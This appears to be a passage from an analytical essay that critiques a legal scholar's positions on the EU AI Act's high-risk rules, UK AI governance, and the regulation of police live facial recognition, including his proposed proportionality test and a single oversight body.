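Gikay would define high-risk uses as those "likely to adversely affect public interest", whether or not the AI is part of a physical product. A list could give examples, but a use could be high-risk without being on it. Regulators would publish guidance, and courts would make the final decision.

His model is the data protection impact assessment in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. An organisation must assess the risks and safeguards before it processes personal data in a way "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The GDPR gives three examples: extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions about people, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National authorities can add their own lists, and a working party of those authorities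 has published nine criteria for deciding other cases.

The obvious objection to an open-ended principle is that companies would not know whether their systems were high-risk. Gikay accepts that "adverse effect" could be subjective, and relies on guidance and examples to make it clearer. But some of his own evidence against the Act strengthens the objection. He cites a 2023 study in which appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify more than 100 business systems and could not tell whether 40% of them were high-risk. This shows that companies could not tell what the list covered, rather than that a closed list leaves things out, as Gikay argues. An open-ended principle would probably leave even more systems in doubt. The study also came out before legislators had agreed the final text, with its Article 6(3) exemptions.

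The comparison with the GDPR has another weakness. An organisation that is unsure whether it needs an impact assessment can do one anyway, as the working party recommended. A provider unsure whether its product is high-risk under the AI Act would have to choose between paying for full compliance, perhaps needlessly, and risking a fine.

Gikay's wording also drops the GDPR's requirement that the risk be *high*. A great many AI systems, including the warehouse robot, could adversely affect the public interest to some degree. A principle limited to serious risks would work better as a supplement to Annex III. Providers of listed systems would know their duties, and a regulator could designate an unlisted system, such as a migration forecaster, as high-risk after finding it dangerous.

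### His advice on facial recognition

In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, Gikay urged it to learn from how British police use live facial recognition (LFR). The Commission's draft had allowed police to use LFR to find suspects in crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Parliament wanted a complete ban. A reported compromise would have allowed LFR for listed crimes punishable by at least five years. Gikay called this unnecessarily restrictive because it left out offences such as fraud and money laundering.

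He argued that EU countries have human rights and data protection laws similar to Britain's, so they could expect to match its record of no wrongful arrests. He also cited a 2019 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 71% of people supported police use of facial recognition in public places if it helped to reduce crime. His evidence of benefits is mixed. The Metropolitan Police found nine suspects in eight live deployments in 2020 and 2022. A larger figure, 149 suspected retail offenders identified in October 2023, came from searching stored CCTV images, not from live recognition. The final Act allows police to make such searches as a high-risk use.

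The final Act is slightly looser on live facial recognition (LFR) than the compromise Gikay criticised. Police may use LFR to find suspects in 16 listed kinds of crime if the maximum sentence is at least four years. Fraud and money laundering are still not on the list. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, and in an urgent case they must request approval within 24 hours of starting. Gikay wrote that British law had a loophole because police could potentially use LFR for any crime, however minor. The list of serious crimes prevents this in the EU, so Britain also had something to learn from the EU.

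### Critics who find the Act too weak

Gikay presented his criticism to a Brussels readership in a September 2024 column for the news site EUobserver, *Where EU efforts to regulate AI fall short*. Many other critics want the Act to be stricter. Wachter (2024), a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, argues that large technology companies and member states successfully lobbied to weaken it, and that it relies too heavily on companies to regulate themselves. Day, Iwańska and colleagues (2024), in *Packed with Loopholes*, argue that it fails to protect civic space and the rule of law, especially when public authorities use AI.

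These critics agree with Gikay that the Act has dangerous gaps, but Wachter's explanation fits the migration example better than Gikay's does. Parliament proposed listing migration forecasting as high-risk, but the proposal was dropped in negotiations with governments that control borders and might want to use such forecasting. More flexible risk classification would not have changed what those governments wanted.

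Gikay's explanation works better for machinery, where two sets of product rules overlapped. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which draws on 15 interviews and a workshop, also recommended a more sector-specific approach to prevent double regulation. Parliament wanted to move all the product laws in Section A to Section B, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the final law moved only machinery.

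### Has the Act been hard to change?

In 2024 Gikay predicted that the EU would struggle to change the Act even if new evidence emerged, because of the political message that reforming something it considered a major success would send, and because doing so would be difficult in practice. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, about fifteen months after the Act entered into force. Parliament approved the agreed text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, and it became law in July 2026.

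The fate of the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, also counts against his prediction. Gikay objected that it gave claimants a right to obtain evidence only when the system was high-risk, so gaps in the Act's list would also leave gaps in compensation. He treated this link between the two laws as settled, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal removed the problem he had identified, but it also left all claimants without the proposed help.

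A more careful version of his prediction holds up better. According to the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein call the Act a "rigidity trap", meaning that the EU finds it harder to adjust the rules in response to evidence than to repeal parts of them. Most changes to the high-risk rules fit this description, since they delay or narrow duties. Csernatoni (2025) had already warned in *The EU’s AI Power Play* that the EU's turn towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight.

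The new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent is an exception. It was not in the Commission's proposal. The Council put it forward in March 2026 to target "nudifier apps", according to Cuatrecasas, and under the amending law it applies from 2 December 2026. The EU can therefore tighten the Act within nine months when enough governments want to. It has not done so for the uses that worry Gikay. The amending law left Annex III unchanged, and the list includes neither migration forecasting nor the software banks use to detect money laundering.

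## His position as the UK turned to AI safety bodies and legislation

The white paper was about AI in particular industries, such as lending, recruitment and medicine. From late 2023 the government paid more attention to the most capable general-purpose models, which no sector regulator covers:

- November 2023: The government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Rishi Sunak also launched an AI Safety Institute to test new models. It has no power to regulate them.
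- February 2024: The government decided to keep the five principles non-statutory for the time being, but said that developers of the most capable models might eventually need binding rules.
- July 2024: The new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. It did not list a bill.
- February 2025: Ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on security and crime, and not on bias or free speech.
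- June 2025: By this point ministers had postponed the AI bill by at least a year, in favour of a broader one.
- 2026: The government announced a Police Reform Bill with provisions on facial recognition, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

### What he said about AI safety

Gikay's 2024 article begins with a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The company heads and researchers who signed it called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gikay puts the word "scientists" in quotation marks when he describes them. He objects that nobody had explained how AI threatened human existence, and finds it odd that people who stood to gain from unregulated AI were warning about it.

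Gikay takes his explanation from Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain. Ng accused large companies of exaggerating the danger so that governments would impose rules that damaged their competitors, especially open-source developers, who let anyone use and modify their software.

Ng's theory explains at most some of the signatures, since university researchers such as Yoshua Bengio also signed. A company's motive for a warning also doesn't show whether the warning is true. And the theory fits poorly with Sandra Wachter's complaint that large technology companies lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act.

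Gikay's account of risk regulation leaves some room for extreme dangers, since he accepts that a ban is appropriate where a use of AI is likely to cause serious harm and nothing can reduce the risk. Otherwise, his incrementalism relies on evidence of actual harm, which would come too late if AI caused human extinction. He doesn't address this problem in the article, and he excludes general-purpose models because they raise too many separate issues.

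General-purpose models don't belong to any one sector, which leaves a gap in Gikay's case for sectoral regulation. *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Gikay, 2023) suggests how he might fill it. He says that incrementalism only works if there is existing law to adjust, and that a large gap in the law may need "a major legislative overhaul". His example is the lack of rules for companies that develop facial recognition for the police. Developers of the most powerful models are a similar case, so a new statute for them would be consistent with his theory.

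Shortly after the policing minister, Chris Philp, suggested letting police search passport photographs for shoplifters, Gikay commented on the AI safety summit. He saw some irony in delegates who were anxious about surveillance meeting in London, which has a vast number of cameras and where police often use live facial recognition. But the summit was held at Bletchley Park, about 50 miles from London.

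### The AI Regulation Bill

The bill that Gikay discusses in 2024 was a private member's bill, which rarely becomes law without government support. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced it in the House of Lords in November 2023. It would have required the minister to create an AI Authority to keep sector regulators consistent, put principles like the white paper's into statute, and provided for businesses to have responsible AI officers.

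Gikay correctly calls this a bill at first, but then refers to it as the "UK AI Act" and describes what it "requires", so a reader could easily think it was in force. The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it fell later that month when Parliament closed for the general election, five weeks before his article came out. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, but it had not passed when that session ended in 2026.

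Gikay supports the AI Authority because it would be the coordinating body he wants, but he finds the bill too sparse and its principles inadequate. He again wants to require regulators to consult the Authority, and to let it demand detailed reports from them and make non-binding recommendations about enforcement. Ministers would set the detailed rules through secondary legislation.

With these powers, the Authority could see which regulators were doing nothing, but it could not make them act. Someone could take a passive regulator to court for breaching its statutory duty, though English courts usually give regulators wide discretion over enforcement. Gikay also sees the minister's ability to change the Authority's powers, or even abolish it, as useful flexibility. But that would make it hard for the Authority to criticise the government. The bill fell, so it never provided the power to make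 the secondary legislation he was relying on.

### Three proposals for police facial recognition

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with LFR. In 2020 the campaigner Ed Bridges won a case against South Wales Police, in which the Court of Appeal found breaches of privacy, data protection and equality law, as Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* recounts. The judges objected that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Gikay has since made three different proposals for filling the gap:

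| | November 2022 | November 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute | Existing law plus national or local policies | A statute plus secondary rules for each use |
| Minor crimes | Excluded, perhaps below a three-year maximum sentence | Excluded by policy, with exceptions | Excluded by law, with exceptions |
| Who authorises LFR | Always a court or similar independent body | Police for open use, a court for covert use | Police, or an independent body for excluded offences |

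Gikay made his earliest proposal in *Facial recognition*, a reply to University of Cambridge researchers who wanted a ban. He argued that whether a deployment was proportionate "should not be a police decision". He also wanted the law to make developers train their software on a diverse enough range of people.

A year later, Gikay had dropped his call for a statute. In the *Cambridge Law Journal*, he argued that human rights law, data protection law and the police's general powers already dealt with most of the risks of live facial recognition. He argued that a national policy could exclude minor crimes and limit where and when police used the technology. Brunel University London's *Existing laws are enough for live facial recognition in public places* quotes him as saying that he had found no evidence from British policing to justify either a ban or a statute.

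The 2023 article makes a much more radical proposal, that police should either give less warning of LFR deployments or look for suspects mainly with covert cameras. They would use LFR openly to find vulnerable people and protect public events. Police announce deployments online and put up signs, which Gikay thought allowed wanted people to stay away. In eight Metropolitan Police deployments between April and June 2023, the cameras scanned more than 97,000 faces and produced five correct alerts, compared with 26 in eight deployments in 2022. He admitted that differences in crowds and watchlists might explain the fall.

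Under Gikay's proposal, a court would approve each covert deployment, either beforehand or, in urgent cases, afterwards. Gikay believed that the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 already required this, but the section he cited applies to local councils. Police forces authorise their own "directed surveillance", the Act's term for covert observation outside homes and private vehicles. The safeguard would therefore have required new legislation, which the article said was unnecessary. In 2026, he did not repeat his proposal for covert deployments.

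### The proportionality test

In his response to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, which opened in December 2025, Gikay asks for an Act that covers all police biometrics, as well as software that infers emotions or intentions. The Act would set general principles and safeguards, and secondary rules would deal with each use.

His test would apply both to LFR and to retrospective searches, which compare a stored image with a database. It has four parts:

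1. Police can always use facial recognition to find a vulnerable person, such as a missing child, or to identify someone who has died.
2. For any other purpose, they must be dealing with serious harm. They should consider the gravity and frequency of the offence, the urgency of the threat, and the number and vulnerability of the victims.
3. An offence punishable only by a short prison term or a fine cannot by itself justify using LFR in public or searching passport and immigration records. Police can still search their own databases for the suspect, or add the suspect to a watchlist if the main purpose of the deployment is to find serious offenders.
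4. In exceptional cases, an independent body can authorise LFR or a passport search for a minor offence.

Gikay's example of a minor offence is intentional harassment under the Public Order Act, which carries up to six months in prison. Police could not scan a crowd solely to find someone who had held up an insulting sign, but they could also look for that person during an operation to find wanted robbers. In a murder case, they could search passport photographs without outside approval if their own records produced no match. At least two officers would have to verify any match from a database search.

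He bases the exclusion partly on *Glukhin v Russia*, a 2023 case in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using LFR to find a peaceful protester accused of an administrative offence. He also relies on a government survey of 3,920 people, in which 88–89% supported police use of LFR for terrorism and murder but only 56% supported it for antisocial behaviour. He takes this as a sign that the public may think LFR disproportionate for low-level crime.

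But 56% is still a majority, and support for using LFR against fraud was only one point higher. Gikay considers large-scale fraud serious enough to justify passport searches, and in 2023 he criticised the EU for leaving fraud off its list. The survey gives him little reason to treat the two so differently.

The test also depends on what counts as a short sentence, and Gikay no longer gives a figure. Common assault has a maximum sentence of six months, so police could not use LFR solely to find someone wanted for it. Theft carries up to seven years in the Crown Court, so a test based on maximum sentences could allow police to use LFR to find shoplifters, as Philp had in mind.

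The watchlist exception is a bigger weakness. Police watchlists contain thousands of people, and a force could usually say its main purpose was to find the serious offenders among them. Most deployments could then continue as before, with minor offenders still on the list.

Gikay would also let police keep searching their own databases for minor offenders because, he argues, people in those databases provided their images for law enforcement. But police photograph people they arrest, many of whom are never convicted. When he wrote, the Police National Database also used the Cognitec software in which the National Physical Laboratory had found bias, which was worst for Black women. Gikay cites that finding as a reason to restrict passport searches, but it applies at least as strongly to the police database searches he would leave unrestricted.

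### Has he changed his mind?

Moving from local policies to a statute could be an example of incrementalism. In 2023 Gikay allowed for new legislation where smaller adjustments could not deal with risks that had proved real. His 2026 plan also resembles the mix of statute and secondary legislation he recommended for AI generally in 2024.

But he cites no new evidence of harm from live facial recognition. The new evidence of bias in his response comes from software that searches stored images. He argues for a statute mainly because future technologies might otherwise lack a clear legal basis and a narrow law would leave gaps. These are sensible reasons, but they support legislating before harm appears, which he had opposed in 2023. He could say that the government had already decided on a new law and was only asking how to design it, but he calls the consultation timely and does not argue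 that existing law is enough.

Gikay has changed his mind about authorisation. In 2022 he wanted a court or similar body to approve every deployment. In 2026 he leaves nearly all approvals to senior police officers because he sees no evidence that the present system is failing. In 2023 he accepted that this system carried a risk of abuse, since nobody independent checked the decisions, and weighed that risk against the delay a court might cause. In the 2026 response he neither mentions his original proposal nor explains why he abandoned it.

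His view on minor crimes has hardly changed. In all three proposals, as in his 2023 Guardian column, he says police should not use LFR just to pursue them.

### One oversight body

For police biometrics, Gikay wants a single new regulator to set standards, enforce them and handle complaints. It could inspect police equipment and require independent testing before police first use a system. This answers the question of who should check each product, which his earlier work left open. The ICO would keep only data protection complaints unrelated to these technologies.

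The new body would cover only law enforcement, so it would be a sector regulator of the kind Gikay favours. This does not directly contradict his 2023 warning against a single regulator for many industries.

His reasons are harder to reconcile with the rest of his work. He says that if the new body and the ICO shared responsibility, they would duplicate proceedings, reach inconsistent decisions and leave gaps where each expected the other to act. Critics make the same objections to sectoral regulation of AI, but there Gikay thinks common principles and a coordinating body can solve the problem, even with many more regulators involved. He doesn't explain why coordination would work between the regulators for transport, insurance and data protection but not between two regulators of police cameras.

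The new body would also have a conflict of interest, because it would authorise exceptional deployments and then decide complaints about whether deployments were lawful. A separate tribunal or court could hear those complaints without bringing back the overlap that worries him.

Shops that use facial recognition would remain under the ICO, and Gikay thinks its enforcement powers can ensure responsible use. But in 2023 he criticised the ICO for hardly ever fining companies, and in the same 2026 response he calls it "already stretched".

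### The case for stopping first

In his response, Gikay lists Matthew Ryder's 2022 legal review as a call for a blanket ban. Gikay's 2023 article describes it more accurately, as a call for police to suspend live facial recognition until Parliament passes a comprehensive statute. Gikay now wants a statute too, so his main disagreement with Ryder is about what police should do in the meantime.

Supporters of suspension argue that innocent people should not bear the risks while the rules are still missing. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3,000 faces for each arrest. People who walk past the cameras cannot refuse to be scanned, and Parliament will find it harder to reject a technology that police forces have already bought and come to depend on. The civil liberties group Statewatch called for a halt to the rollout in its *Submission to Home Office consultation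 on a new legal framework*. It also advised against copying the EU AI Act, because it thinks the Act's safeguards are too weak rather than too rigid.

Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against live facial recognition, objected that passers-by have no meaningful way to give or withdraw consent. Gikay replies that the official code on surveillance cameras compares the consent it requires to "policing by consent", which means general public support for the police rather than permission from each person. He is right about the code, and requiring everyone's permission would rule out most ordinary CCTV as well. But if consent means general support, a vote in Parliament would be better evidence of it than a policy written by the police.

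Another objection is that surveillance deters people from taking part in public life. Daragh Murray suggested that LFR might keep people away from the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival. Gikay calls this implausible because about two million people came, but attendance could have been that high even if some people stayed at home. He accepts that the worry is more serious at political protests. Yet his four-part test has no separate rule for protests, so police could still use LFR at a demonstration to look for people wanted for serious crimes.

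His best argument against a moratorium is that it would stop police from gathering the evidence needed to write good rules. Researchers could still measure accuracy and bias with volunteers, as they did in London and Cardiff. But only real deployments can show how officers treat people after a false alert. A small, independently monitored trial would be a reasonable compromise, though much more limited than what British police now do.

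In January 2026, Gikay predicted that opponents would stop calling for bans and instead call for restrictions that would make the technology useless. That June, digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of the human rights protections they considered the "minimum, necessary", according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). The groups had at least moved on to debating when police use is acceptable, which is the debate Gikay says he wants.

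### What the court and the government decided

Shaun Thompson, the anti-knife-crime campaigner whom officers stopped after a false match, challenged the Metropolitan Police in the High Court with support from Big Brother Watch and lost in April 2026 (The Guardian, 2026). The result supports Gikay's 2023 view that police could use LFR lawfully without a new statute. It does not show that existing law protects people well enough, and the government went ahead with legislation despite the ruling.

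The Home Office had promised to answer the consultation within 12 weeks, but did so only on 4 November 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog to oversee police use of current and future technologies. That is close to the broad law and single oversight body Gikay had asked for. He can't take much credit for the watchdog, because the government had already proposed a single body in the consultation.

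Three weeks later, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology to examine whether new tools, including LFR, are delivering the benefits police forces expected (*New inquiry*, 2026).
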